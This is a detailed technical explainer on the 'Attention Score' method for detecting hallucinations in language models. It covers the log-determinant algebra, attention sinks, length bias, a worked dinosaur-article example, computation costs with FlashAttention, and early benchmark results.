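A token's log self-weight can fall because its score for itself falls or because its scores for earlier tokens rise. Scores of 1.10, 0 and 0 produce the third row of the example, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the token's own score drops from 0 to −0.81, the row becomes (0.675, 0.225, 0.1). If its score for the first token rises from 1.10 to 2.08 instead, the row becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The log self-weight falls from −1.61 to −2.30 in both cases, so both changes have the same effect on the Attention Score.

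For small changes, token *j*'s log self-weight changes by $1-A_{jj}$ times the change in its score for itself, and by $-A_{jk}$ times the change in its score for an earlier token *k*. When self-weights are well below one per cent, as in the dinosaur article, the log self-weight therefore changes by almost as much as the token's score for itself. A change in the score for an earlier token has an effect proportional to the attention that token already receives from *j*. Adding the same amount to every score in the row leaves the self-weight unchanged.

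### Scoring only the answer

The reduction also holds if a researcher keeps only the rows and columns for the answer tokens, because a block cut from a triangular matrix along its diagonal is itself triangular. If the first token of the example is the prompt, the remaining block is

$$
\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0.2&0.2\end{pmatrix}.
$$

Its determinant is again 0.02, and its mean log-determinant over two tokens is −1.96. The rows now sum to 0.1 and 0.4 because the block leaves out attention to the prompt. The prompt still affects the score because the softmax that produced the self-weights included the prompt tokens. Rescaling the rows to sum to one would remove that influence, but it would also change the score. The rows would become (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), with a determinant of 0.5.

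Volodichev and colleagues average the log self-weights over the answer tokens only, so that a long prompt doesn't dominate the score. They describe this as a different feature from the original score and have not compared how well the two detect hallucinations.

*Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.attention_score*, from LM-Polygraph, a software library for estimating model uncertainty, has an option to use only the generated tokens. It also differs from the original formula in other ways, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. It adds 10⁻¹² to each self-weight before taking the logarithm, so a weight rounded to zero contributes −27.6 instead of minus infinity. It averages over heads but does not divide by the number of tokens. It also reverses the sign, so smaller self-weights mean more uncertainty, the opposite of the original reading. Each token then adds a term that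 is zero or positive, so longer texts tend to get higher uncertainty values.

### What the mask must do

The proof requires a mask that blocks attention to later tokens and always allows each token to attend to itself. If a token couldn't attend to itself, its diagonal entry would be zero and the log-determinant would be minus infinity.

The reduction fails with bidirectional attention, in which tokens also attend to later ones. If each of two tokens splits its attention equally between itself and the other, both self-weights are 0.5 but the determinant is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0. If the rows of the attention matrix are instead (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3), the determinant is −0.5, which has no real logarithm. A researcher could still average the logs of the self-weights here, but the result would not be a log-determinant.

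Some current systems use both causal and bidirectional attention. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a model that uses bidirectional attention within short patches of audio and in a small module that drafts several tokens at once for the main model to check. The reduction to self-weights does not apply to those parts.

Sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to itself and a fixed number of recent tokens, keeps the map triangular. But it changes the typical size of the self-weights, because each token spreads its attention over fewer tokens. With equal scores, the 1,000th token of a text has a self-weight of 1/1,000 (logarithm −6.91) under full causal attention and 1/128 (logarithm −4.85) with a window of 128 tokens. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 39 layers that use a 128-token window and 9 that use full attention, so scores from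 its different layers could differ because of the window alone.

### A learned term in the softmax

Ordinary softmax forces each row to sum to one, even when a head has nothing useful to gather. In many models, one token, usually the first, then receives a large share of attention whatever the text contains, and researchers call it an attention sink. Some newer models give each head a learned number *b*, also called a sink, that competes with the real tokens:

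$$
A_{jk}=\frac{e^{s_{jk}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{i\le j}e^{s_{ji}}}.
$$

Xiaomi uses this formula in MiMo-V2-Flash, following the design of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. In tests on a smaller model with sliding windows of 128 tokens, adding the term raised accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54.9 to 58.3 per cent.

The later tokens still get zero weight, so the map stays triangular and its determinant is still the product of the self-weights. But each row now sums to less than one, and the self-weights are smaller. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that the extra term is equivalent to multiplying every weight in an ordinary softmax row by the same factor. For a self-weight, this gives

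$$
\log A_{jj}=s_{jj}-L_j+\log g_j,
\qquad
g_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,b-L_j}}.
$$

The factor $g_j$ lies between zero and one, and it is small when the row's scores are low compared with *b*. If *b* is 1.61 in the example, the factor for the third row is one half, and the row becomes (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). The log self-weight falls from −1.61 to −2.30 although the scores have not changed. Even the first token's self-weight is now below 1.

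The learned term also adds a third way for a self-weight to fall. If all three scores in the row drop by 1, the self-weight stays at 0.2 under ordinary softmax but falls from 0.1 to about 0.054 with the learned term. Since the factor varies across tokens and texts, it can change how the Attention Score ranks answers. Dividing each row by its sum removes the factor and restores the ordinary softmax weights, so a study of such a model should state which weights it used.

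*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested such a term but left it out because it brought no clear or consistent improvement and the first token still acted as a sink in several heads.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) uses a learned sink and also merges groups of earlier tokens into single compressed entries. Each token attends to some of these entries and to a window of recent individual tokens. The columns of the resulting map no longer correspond one to one with its rows, so the map is not a square token-by-token matrix and has no determinant. The window presumably includes the token itself, in which case its self-weight still exists and a researcher could average the logarithms of the self-weights directly. In the newer *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026), only the first two of the 40 layers use sliding-window attention alone, so the middle layers that Sriramanan and colleagues recommend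 would not give an ordinary attention map.

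## What can the Attention Score tell us, and what can it not?

If the last row of the three-token map changes from (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the third token draws mostly on the second token instead of the first. Its self-weight is still 0.2, so the Attention Score is still −1.30.

In a real text, such a change could mean that a token draws on an earlier mistake in the answer instead of a reference document. A head's output for a token is a weighted sum of value vectors, which the head computes from the hidden states. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the value vectors of the first two tokens, the output changes by $0.5(v_2-v_1)$, which may be large. The score stays the same because a self-weight fixes only the total attention to earlier tokens.

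Sriramanan and colleagues justify both scores by arguing that eigenvalues and singular values capture the interaction between token representations. This argument is reasonable for the Hidden Score, where each term depends on several vectors, but misleading for an attention map, whose eigenvalues reflect nothing about the weights between different tokens except their total. Yeats and colleagues more accurately describe the Attention Score as a measure of how much each token attends to itself.

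A token keeps its own information even if its self-weight is close to zero, because each layer adds the output of attention to the existing hidden state. The token draws on earlier text by attending to earlier tokens, and more of that attention means a lower self-weight. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* nevertheless interprets high self-weights as a sign that the model is building coherently on its previous inference. This interpretation could still hold indirectly, if lower layers had already added information from the earlier reasoning to the token's hidden state.

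Indirect effects could also make the score correlate with the sources a token used. When a token draws on a different source in one layer, its hidden state changes, and so do the queries and keys that later layers compute from it. The self-weights in those layers may then rise or fall. The algebra doesn't determine whether the correlation would be positive or negative.

### Detectors that use the other weights

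Some detectors use attention between different tokens. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) examines how much each answer token attends to the token just before it. This weight differs clearly between correct and incorrect answers in only a few heads, and the differences are substantial only for the two preceding tokens. The Attention Score leaves out attention between different tokens. It also combines all the heads of a layer, so even a clear change of self-weight in one of 32 heads would have to stand out against the variation in the other 31.

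van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, measures how far each row of an attention map is from uniform attention. For a row with *T* visible tokens, this divergence equals log *T* minus the row's entropy, so it is zero when the token attends equally to all of them and grows as its attention becomes more concentrated. Another statistic is the lookback ratio, which Volodichev and colleagues compute as the average attention per prompt token, divided by the sum of that average and the average per answer token.

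The table shows these measures for the two versions of the third row, with the first token as the prompt and the other two as the answer.

| Third row | Self-weight | Weight on previous token | Divergence from uniform | Lookback ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

Only the self-weight is the same in both rows. The other measures also miss some differences between rows. For example, the divergence is the same for (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), because it depends on how uneven the weights are, not on which token gets the most. Van Dijk also trains a classifier on the divergences of all heads, which requires labelled answers. The Attention Score doesn't need labels, but it ignores most of the attention map.

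### How attention sinks lower the score

A token can give nearly all its attention to earlier tokens and still get almost no information from them. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that the 405-billion-parameter Llama model gives almost 80 per cent of its attention to the first token in a typical prompt. This token, usually a special marker for the beginning of the text, acts as an attention sink.

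Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much information tokens exchange. If every head in every layer blended many tokens, the hidden states would become too similar. They illustrate this with a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it sharply. Otherwise, the head attends to the first token, whose value vector is very short, so the head adds very little to the hidden state.

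Each row sums to one, so attention to the sink leaves less for everything else, including the token itself. With uniform attention, the 300th token has a self-weight of 1/300, whose logarithm is −5.70. If 80 per cent of its attention goes to the first token and the rest is divided evenly, its self-weight falls to 0.2/299, whose logarithm is −7.31. The drop of 1.61 would be the same if the 80 per cent went to a sentence in a reference document that contained the right answer. A low self-weight can therefore come from a head that attends to relevant text or from one that does almost nothing.

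The effect is largest when the sink is already strong. Suppose its share of a token's attention rises from 80 to 90 per cent, while the proportions among the other weights stay the same. The self-weight halves, and its logarithm falls by 0.69. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent lowers the logarithm by only 0.12.

Researchers disagree about whether sinks carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink encodes global information that shapes the model's output. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* trains a classifier on the attention that tokens receive, and finds that the classifier relies most on sinks with unusually long value vectors, which can strongly affect a head's output. The Attention Score cannot distinguish these sinks from ones that have little effect on the output, because the attention map does not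 include value vectors.

The same paper notes that strong sinks lower the Attention Score, and it associates hallucination with attention concentrated on sinks. If sinks were the main influence on the score, hallucinated answers would score lower, which is the opposite of what Sriramanan and colleagues propose. The strongest sink is almost always in the prompt, where it can lower the self-weights of all answer tokens. Weaker sinks are more often in the answer and affect only the tokens after them.

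Under ordinary softmax, the first token's log self-weight is always zero. Its strength as a sink therefore affects the score only through the other tokens, even when it is the strongest sink in the text. The zero also raises the average slightly, mainly in short texts. If every other token had a log self-weight of −5, a 10-token text would score −4.50 and a 1,000-token text −5.00.

Scores may also depend on whether the input includes the beginning marker. When Barbero and colleagues removed it from Gemma 7B's input, the attention maps became much smoother, which presumably changed the self-weights too. Qwen3 does not define such a marker, so Volodichev and colleagues treat the first token of its chat format as the sink. A study that reports Attention Scores should therefore describe the exact input format.

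### Why tiny self-weights count so much

A tenfold rise adds 2.30 to the sum of logarithms, whether it is from 0.000001 to 0.00001 or from 0.09 to 0.9. The first change shifts less than 0.001 per cent of a token's attention and can hardly affect the head's output, while the second shifts 81 per cent.

This matters because heads differ widely in how much tokens attend to themselves. Suppose one head in a layer has self-weights around 0.5 and another around 0.000001. Their average self-weight is about 0.25, but the average of their logarithms corresponds to a self-weight of about 0.0007. If random variation doubles the tiny weights, the score changes as much as it would if the larger weights doubled.

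A single token has less influence. If 99 tokens have self-weights of 0.01 and the 100th has a self-weight of 0.0000000001, that token lowers the average logarithm by 0.18. The score shifts by more only when very small weights are common, as they are in heads that give almost all their attention to a sink. In such heads, the score mostly tracks small changes in the little attention that doesn't go to the sink.

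### Longer texts score lower

Sriramanan and colleagues describe dividing by the number of tokens as a key advantage of their score because it accounts for differences in length. But the score still depends somewhat on length, as the Hidden Score does, because later tokens can attend to more of the text and so usually have smaller self-weights.

Uniform attention gives a simple baseline. The *j*th token divides its attention equally among *j* tokens, including itself, so its self-weight is 1/*j*. The Attention Score, averaged over heads, is then

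$$
-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log j\;=\;-\frac{\log m!}{m}\;\approx\;1-\log m ,
$$

where the approximation holds for long texts. The baseline is −1.51 for 10 tokens, −3.64 for 100 and −5.91 for 1,000. Once a text is fairly long, doubling its length lowers the baseline by about 0.69.

A longer prompt has the same effect on the tokens of the answer, because each of them can then see more tokens. If the prompt has *n* tokens and the answer has *r*, the average baseline over the answer tokens is

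$$
-\frac{1}{r}\log\frac{(n+r)!}{n!} .
$$

The table gives the values for a 50-token answer.

| Prompt tokens | Baseline over the answer tokens | Baseline over the whole text |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −3.47 | −3.14 |
| 100 | −4.83 | −4.03 |
| 1,000 | −6.93 | −5.96 |

Adding 900 tokens of reference material to a 100-token prompt lowers the answer's baseline by 2.10, even if the answer stays the same. Leaving the prompt tokens out of the average does not prevent this. A longer answer also lowers the whole-text baseline, which after a 100-token prompt is −4.03 for a 50-token answer and −4.72 for a 200-token answer.

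These differences are large compared with the effect of a short error. Suppose a false phrase in a 500-token text raises the log self-weights of ten tokens by 0.5 each. This raises the score by 0.01. Making the text ten tokens longer lowers the baseline by about 0.02, which more than cancels the increase.

The formula assumes uniform attention, which real heads do not have, so it cannot predict actual scores. A head that gives a fixed 80 per cent of its attention to a sink and spreads the rest evenly has lower self-weights than a uniform head, but they shrink with position at nearly the same rate. In a head that attends only to the last few tokens, self-weights barely depend on position. A layer usually contains a mixture of such heads, so researchers have to measure how strongly its score depends on length.

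One possible correction adds log *j* to each token's log self-weight before averaging. The result compares the self-weight with the share the token would give itself under uniform attention, so it is zero when attention is uniform. Other attention statistics already include similar adjustments. Volodichev and colleagues divide a row's entropy by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens to make positions comparable, and van Dijk's divergence contains the term log *T*. Adding log *j* would overcorrect heads that attend only to nearby tokens. Still, comparing the corrected score's AUROC with the original's would help show how much of the original's performance comes from length.

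Length can help or harm detection, depending on the data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) examined RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on supplied documents. For one 13-billion-parameter model, 27 per cent of the shortest fifth of answers contained hallucinations, as did 85 per cent of the longest fifth. The length baseline would give the longer answers lower scores, so it would push the Attention Score in the wrong direction. The paper found no consistent relationship between length and the uncertainty estimates it tested, which suggests that not every detector has this problem.

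*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that, on three question-answering datasets, simple measures of answer length often matched or outperformed more complex hallucination detectors. But van Dijk found that prompt length and answer length were at best weakly related to correctness when a small Llama model answered trivia questions. A study of the Attention Score should therefore report how well length alone performs on the same answers.

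An experiment by Yeats and colleagues produced the results the baseline would predict. When they repeated an answer several times with inconsistent values, the text became longer and the score fell, with AUROCs between 0.00 and 0.13. When they cut answers short, the score rose, with AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.99. Length may not be the only cause, however, because repetition also gives later tokens earlier copies of the same words to attend to, which could lower their self-weights at any length.

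Sriramanan and colleagues offer some evidence that the score is stable across topics. On three parts of one dataset, its average was −4.97, −4.94 and −5.12. Under uniform attention, a text of about 400 tokens would score −5, so the similar averages could reflect similar lengths. Sriramanan and colleagues also don't show that the score separates true from false answers equally well in each part.

### What the "Big Al" example shows

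The article about the Allosaurus "Big Al" avoids most of these problems with length. The prompt contains five references and asks for a blog article based only on them. The true and false versions have the same number of tokens because "Tyrannosaurus" is two tokens longer than "Allosaurus", while "Song" is one token shorter than "Ballad" and the title appears twice. Corresponding words are never more than a couple of positions apart, and at position 300, a shift of one position changes the baseline by only 0.003.

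Sriramanan and colleagues compare true and false versions of three phrases. The false version has the higher mean log self-weight each time, by 0.43 for the title, 0.77 for the channel and 0.29 for the dinosaur. (Their individual values for the true channel and dinosaur phrases average −6.65 and −5.89, not the stated −6.60 and −5.91, but this makes little difference.) They conclude that the model's internal representations indicate the presence of hallucinated text.

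Each phrase includes the altered words and some words that both versions share. Separating the two gives the following means.

| Words | False version | True version |
|---|---|---|
| "Song" / "Ballad" | −4.98 | −5.63 |
| "of Big Al" | −5.71 | −6.29 |
| "National Geographic" / "Discovery" | −5.04 | −6.23 |
| "Channel" | −5.84 | −6.70 |
| "Tyrannosaurus" / "Allosaurus" | −5.57 | −5.41 |
| Shared words after the dinosaur's name | −5.65 | −6.18 |

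The wrong dinosaur's name has slightly lower self-weights than the right one, the opposite of what was expected. The higher mean for the false phrase comes entirely from the words that follow, such as "specimen called", which are identical in both versions. Sriramanan and colleagues take these higher values as evidence that the model is sensitive to the preceding error. But the shared words follow different text, so their self-weights could change after any substitution, even one that kept the sentence true.

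One rival explanation is that the tokenizer splits the words differently. "Allosaurus" has three tokens and "Tyrannosaurus" has five, including a lone "n" with a log self-weight of −6.60. Without that token, the mean for "Tyrannosaurus" would be −5.31, higher than for "Allosaurus". The comparison of the two names therefore depends on how the tokenizer splits "Tyrannosaurus". Token splits are a poor explanation for the rest of the table, though, because the shared words have the same splits in both versions and still show gaps of 0.5 to 0.9.

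Self-weights might instead be higher for words that fit their context poorly. The channel name "National Geographic" counts against the simpler idea that they are higher for unfamiliar words. "Geographic" very often follows "National", but its log self-weight of −4.46 is the highest published value. The word may still be unexpected in this article.

That context comes mainly from the references, which leads to what is probably the strongest rival explanation. The first reference begins with the title "The Ballad of Big Al", and the others presumably contain more of the true details. When a phrase in the article repeats one in the references, some heads can attend to the earlier occurrence. Induction heads, for example, attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. This attention lowers the self-weights of the copied words. "Song" breaks the match with the reference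 title, so the words "of Big Al" that follow it may attend less to the reference and keep higher self-weights.

By a rough calculation, copying could produce a gap of the observed size. The shared words after the dinosaur's name differ by 0.53 on average across the layer's 32 heads, or 17 in total. If a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on a matching passage and reduces all its other weights in proportion, its log self-weight falls by 2.30. If seven or eight heads did this in the true version but not in the false one, that would account for the whole difference. The published values are averages over heads, so we cannot tell from them whether this happened.

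Both explanations fit the example because the false statements are also the ones that depart from the references. Testing true statements in new words and false statements copied from a faulty reference, at matched lengths, would separate the two explanations. If the score responds to copying, the true statements should have high self-weights and the false ones low self-weights. If it responds to falsehood, the reverse should hold. Answers written without references would be a partial test, since the only text left to copy would be the question and the answer itself.

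How the errors got into the article may also matter. The pair comes from FAVA, a dataset in which a language model inserted errors into correct text. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that such edits can change the probability of the whole sequence, and scores based on the model's output probabilities outperformed the Attention Score on this part of FAVA. An inserted error may therefore fit the surrounding text less well than one the model would make itself, which would make it easier to detect.

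The example also gives no values for one phrase that the false article changes, from "Late Jurassic" to "Early Jurassic". To show that the pattern extends beyond the selected phrases, Sriramanan and colleagues plot the running total of the differences in log self-weight between the two versions. They report that the false version's total stays higher over the whole sequence. But a running total can stay positive because of a large early gap, even if many later differences are negative. The false title is also one token shorter, which misaligns the two versions for most of the article, so the plot often compares different words at the same position.

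## How are the scores computed, and what do they cost?

Both scores start from one teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the answer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes roughly 7 billion multiplications per token, or about 2 trillion for a 300-token text. If the pass is only for scoring, it can stop at the chosen layer, which saves more than a third of the computation for a detector that uses layer 20 of 32.

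### The steps for each score

To get the Hidden Score at one layer, a program takes these steps:

1. Record every token's hidden state after that layer, and convert the values to at least 32-bit precision.
2. Compute the singular values of the resulting *d* × *m* matrix.
3. Add up their logarithms, multiply by 2 and divide by *m*.

The second step accounts for nearly all the extra computation. This computation grows as $dm^2$ when *m* ≤ *d*, so doubling the number of tokens quadruples it.

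Sriramanan and colleagues use a singular value decomposition (SVD), but the score needs only the product of the singular values, which other factorisations can give with less computation. A QR factorisation gives the distances $r_j$ directly, and a Cholesky factorisation of the Gram matrix into $R^{\top}R$ gives the same distances. For a 300-token text, computing the Gram matrices of all 32 layers takes about 12 billion multiplications, less than 1 per cent of the forward pass, and factoring them adds very little.

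Cholesky is less accurate than QR because it works on the Gram matrix, whose eigenvalues are the squares of the hidden states' singular values. In 32-bit arithmetic, rounding errors can obscure any singular value smaller than about 1/4,000 of the largest. Hidden states with a few extreme entries, like those Chen and colleagues found, could easily have singular values that far apart. QR avoids the squaring by working on the hidden states directly.

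The Attention Score at one layer also takes three steps:

1. Get each token's self-weight in every head.
2. Take the logarithms, with a lower limit in case a weight has rounded to zero.
3. Add them up over all tokens and heads, and divide by *m*.

The last two steps involve only *a* × *m* numbers, or 9,600 for a 300-token text and 32 heads, so they take almost no time. The first step is also fast for short texts but can become very slow for long ones.

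### Running times on Llama-2

Sriramanan and colleagues timed seven methods using the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model and one Nvidia A5000 GPU. They averaged the times over FAVA-Annotation, a set of answers in which people marked the errors.

| Method | What it does | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Prompt | Asks the model whether the answer is true | 0.17 |
| Attention Score | Averages log self-weights | 0.22 |
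| Logit Entropy | Measures uncertainty in the output probabilities | 0.23 |
| Hidden Score | Computes singular values of the hidden states | 2.72 |
| FAVA model | Marks errors with a specially trained model | 9.71 |
| SelfCheckGPT-Prompt | Asks the model whether extra answers support the first | 75.87 |
| INSIDE | Compares the hidden states of several answers | 97.64 |

The times for SelfCheckGPT-Prompt and INSIDE include both generating and comparing the extra answers. These times would be shorter if the user sampled fewer answers, generated them in parallel (which takes more memory) or already had them for another purpose. In their accuracy tests, Sriramanan and colleagues used 20 extra answers per prompt, whereas INSIDE's own setup uses ten.

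The paper reports speed-ups of "up to 45x and 450x". These figures match the Attention Score, which is 44 times faster than the FAVA model and 444 times faster than INSIDE. The Hidden Score is about 4 times faster than FAVA and 36 times faster than INSIDE.

The times for the two log-determinant scores cover all 32 layers, but a detector needs scores from every layer only while someone is choosing which layer to use. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, for example, chooses the layer on a validation set. After that, the Hidden Score requires only one SVD per answer, which should take less than 0.1 seconds on the same hardware.

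Sriramanan and colleagues do not say whether the times include the forward pass. Self-Prompt needs a forward pass and takes 0.17 seconds, so the pass could account for most of the Attention Score's 0.22 seconds. They attribute the Hidden Score's additional 2.5 seconds to the SVD.

### Why long texts exhaust the memory

The simplest way to get the self-weights is to store each attention map and read its diagonal. A map has $m^2$ entries for $m$ tokens, and a layer has one map per head. With 32 heads and two bytes per entry, the maps of one layer take about 6 megabytes for 300 tokens and 1 GiB for 4,096 tokens. At 32,768 tokens they take 64 GiB, as Volodichev and colleagues calculate for the open model Qwen3-8B. The Attention Score uses only the diagonals, which at that length are one in every 32,768 entries.

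The H100 GPU used in the experiments has 94 gigabytes of memory, and the model occupies some of it. Storing the attention maps of all 36 layers would take 152 GiB at only 8,400 tokens. A program can save memory by processing one layer at a time and discarding its maps, but at 32,768 tokens even one layer's maps are a problem.

Processing one head at a time would reduce the 64 GiB to 2 GiB, but it is slower. On inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens, looping over the heads took 35.9 milliseconds per layer, compared with 1.19 milliseconds for processing them all at once.

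### Looking up self-weights after FlashAttention

Most current systems never store the attention maps. They use FlashAttention, an algorithm that computes exact attention in small blocks. For each token, it goes through the earlier tokens block by block and keeps only the largest score so far, a running sum of exponentials and a running weighted sum of value vectors. After the last block, it divides the weighted sum by the sum of exponentials to get the head's output.

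It also stores one number per token, the log-sum-exp $L_j$ introduced earlier, because training uses this normaliser to recompute attention weights. Volodichev and colleagues use $L_j$ to recover each log self-weight as $s_{jj}-L_j$. Computing $s_{jj}$ requires only the token's own query and key.

The third row of the earlier example, with scores 1.10, 0 and 0, shows how this works. Suppose the first tile contains the first two scores. The largest is 1.10, and the sum of exponentials relative to it is $1+e^{-1.10}$, or 1.33. The second tile contains the token's score for itself, which adds 0.33 to the sum. The normaliser is then 1.10 + log 1.67 = 1.61, and the log self-weight is 0 − 1.61 = −1.61. This is the correct value, log 0.2, and the program computes it without storing the row.

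The lookup takes about one million inner products per layer for 32,768 tokens and 32 heads, while computing all the attention scores takes 17 billion. The table compares how the methods scale, where *d* is the length of a hidden state and *a* is the number of heads.

| Method | Extra arithmetic per layer | Memory per layer | Memory at 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Score | $dm^2$ | $dm$ for the hidden states | 32 MiB |
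| Attention Score from stored maps | $am$, once the maps exist | $am^2$ | 1 GiB |
| Attention Score by lookup | $dm$ | $am$ | 0.5 MiB |

Some attention statistics take more computation than the log-determinant scores. The total attention that a token receives, which some detectors use to find attention sinks, depends on the normalisers of all later tokens, so a program has to finish the first pass and then compute every attention score again.

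Volodichev and colleagues measured how long it takes to extract the statistics behind five detectors together, including two that need this second pass. Extracting them for all heads and layers of Qwen3-8B added 16 per cent to the time of a forward pass at 2,000 tokens and 1.4 per cent at 35,000. The Attention Score alone should add less. The overhead was higher for the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, about 170 per cent at 2,000 tokens and 6 per cent at 35,000, because its forward pass is so short.

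For inputs below about 600 tokens, computing the statistics added roughly 60 milliseconds to a Qwen3-8B pass, regardless of length. The increase was somewhat larger in a breakdown of five inputs with 90 to 253 tokens, where the pass took 108 milliseconds instead of 33, although the GPU was busy for only 5 milliseconds longer. Most of the delay came from Python code that launches many small operations and waits for their results. Volodichev and colleagues expect that compiled code could remove most of it.

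Storing the maps is therefore reasonable for short texts. On inputs of up to about 1,000 tokens, it took 1.19 milliseconds per layer, compared with 1.26 milliseconds for the new method. The new method is faster on longer texts. For a 7,200-token input that included a 785-token answer, storing the maps of the answer tokens added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB of memory to the pass, while the new method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB.

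The published code works only on finished answers. If the scoring model also wrote the answer, a program could in principle collect the self-weights during generation and avoid the extra pass, but Volodichev and colleagues have not implemented this. The code also doesn't support sliding-window attention. In models with a learned term in the softmax, the result of a lookup depends on whether the stored normaliser includes that term.

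### Rounding errors and zero weights

Stored maps are also less accurate. In Volodichev and colleagues' comparison, the standard method stores them in bf16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. In their least favourable test condition, the mean error of a log self-weight, measured against a 64-bit calculation, was 2.0 × 10⁻² for the stored maps and 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the lookup.

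They attribute the larger error to rounding each weight to bf16. But this rounding changes each weight's logarithm by at most about 0.004, so other steps must contribute too. The stored-map method also had a mean error of 0.011 in the normaliser, which suggests that rounding the scores before the softmax is part of the cause.

An error of 0.02 probably makes little difference to detection, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average over tokens. On short inputs, the averaged feature differed by only 0.04 per cent between the two methods. Memory is a stronger reason to use the lookup.

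Weights that round to zero are a more serious problem, because a single one makes the whole layer's score minus infinity. This can easily happen in fp16, a 16-bit format that is more precise than bf16 but has a narrower range. It rounds any weight below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero.

The usual remedy is clamping, which means replacing every value below a small limit ε with ε before taking the logarithm. The program must first convert the weights to a format with a wider range, because fp16 would round a limit as small as 10⁻¹² to zero too.

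The choice of ε affects the score when zeros are common. If 1 per cent of the self-weights are zero, they contribute −0.14 to the average with ε = 10⁻⁶ and −0.28 with ε = 10⁻¹². In the earlier example of a false phrase in a 500-token text, the error changed the score by only 0.01. Studies should therefore report ε and how often it applies.

The lookup largely avoids the problem because it never computes the weight. If a token's score for itself is −20 and the normaliser is 10, the log self-weight is −30. The corresponding weight, about 10⁻¹³, would round to zero in fp16. Volodichev and colleagues still clamp each term, but they don't give the value of ε. Clamping keeps extreme values from dominating the average, but it removes differences among values below the limit.

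### Scoring the whole text or only the answer

The formulas in Sriramanan et al. and Yeats et al. average over every token of the prompt and the answer, while Volodichev et al. use only the answer tokens. The released LLM-Check code may not include the same tokens as the published formula, so anyone reproducing the original results would need to check the code.

For a prompt of *n* tokens and an answer of *r* tokens, the two versions of the Attention Score are related by

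$$
\text{whole-text score}\;=\;\frac{n\,P+r\,A}{n+r},
$$

where *P* is the average over the prompt tokens and *A* the average over the answer tokens. The causal mask makes *P* the same for every answer to a given prompt. Both versions therefore rank answers of equal length to the same prompt identically, and they can disagree only when the prompts or the answer lengths differ.

With a 1,000-token prompt and a 50-token answer, raising *A* by 0.5 raises the whole-text score by 0.024. A difference of 0.1 between the averages of two such prompts changes the score by 0.095, about four times as much. In a dataset with many different prompts, this variation between prompts can hide differences between true and false answers.

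Including the prompt tokens might also help detection if a model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar questions and the tokens of those questions have unusual self-weights. Volodichev and colleagues did not compare the two versions in detection, so their results don't show which is more accurate.

Even when only the answer is scored, the model must process the prompt, because the answer tokens attend to it. But a program can process a shared prompt once and reuse the results for many answers. It also needs to store only the answer's rows of each attention map. For a 500-token answer at the end of a 32,768-token text, storing only those rows reduces the 64 GiB per layer to about 1 GiB, not counting temporary copies.

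For the Hidden Score, "answer only" can mean two things. One version keeps the prompt but averages only the answer's terms, so each distance is still measured from the span of all earlier tokens. The other removes the prompt's hidden states and computes a new Gram matrix from the answer alone. In the three-token example with hidden states (2, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), suppose the first token is the prompt. The first version gives 0, because both answer tokens lie at a distance of 1. The second gives (log 2)/2, or about 0.35, because the second token's distance is now its full length, √2, including the part that overlaps with the prompt.

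The second version takes much less computation when the prompt is long. For 50 answer tokens in a 1,050-token text, the work falls by a factor of 441. A text with more tokens than hidden dimensions automatically scores minus infinity, and the second version avoids this as long as the answer itself stays within that limit. However, it no longer measures whether the answer's hidden states add anything to those of the prompt, which could matter when the prompt contains the reference material.

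## How well did the scores do in their first tests?

In 2024, Sriramanan and colleagues tested the scores on four collections of answers, using open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters as scorers. They report AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100, where random guessing gives 50. The Attention Score clearly beat every other method on one collection, but on the other three its results were much closer to those of simpler methods, or worse.

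### The main test

The answers in the main test, FAVA-Annotation, come from *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models* (Mishra, Asai and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 each responded to 200 questions and instructions that call for factual knowledge. Twenty students then marked false or unverifiable statements in the 600 answers, with two students reading each answer. The students agreed on whether a sentence contained an error 75.1 per cent of the time. About 65 per cent of the answers contained at least one error.

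Sriramanan and colleagues tested the scores on 167 answers with at least one marked error and 167 with none. An answer with one wrong date counts as hallucinated, as does one that is entirely invented. The scorers received no reference documents. The last column of the table gives the share of hallucinated answers each method catches when it wrongly flags at most 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Method | Scoring model | Layer | AUROC | Caught at 5% false positives |
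|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Score | Llama-2-7B | 21 | 72.34 | 14.97% |
| Attention Score | Vicuna-7B | 19 | 71.69 | 24.55% |
| Attention Score | Llama-3-8B | 23 | 68.19 | 15.57% |
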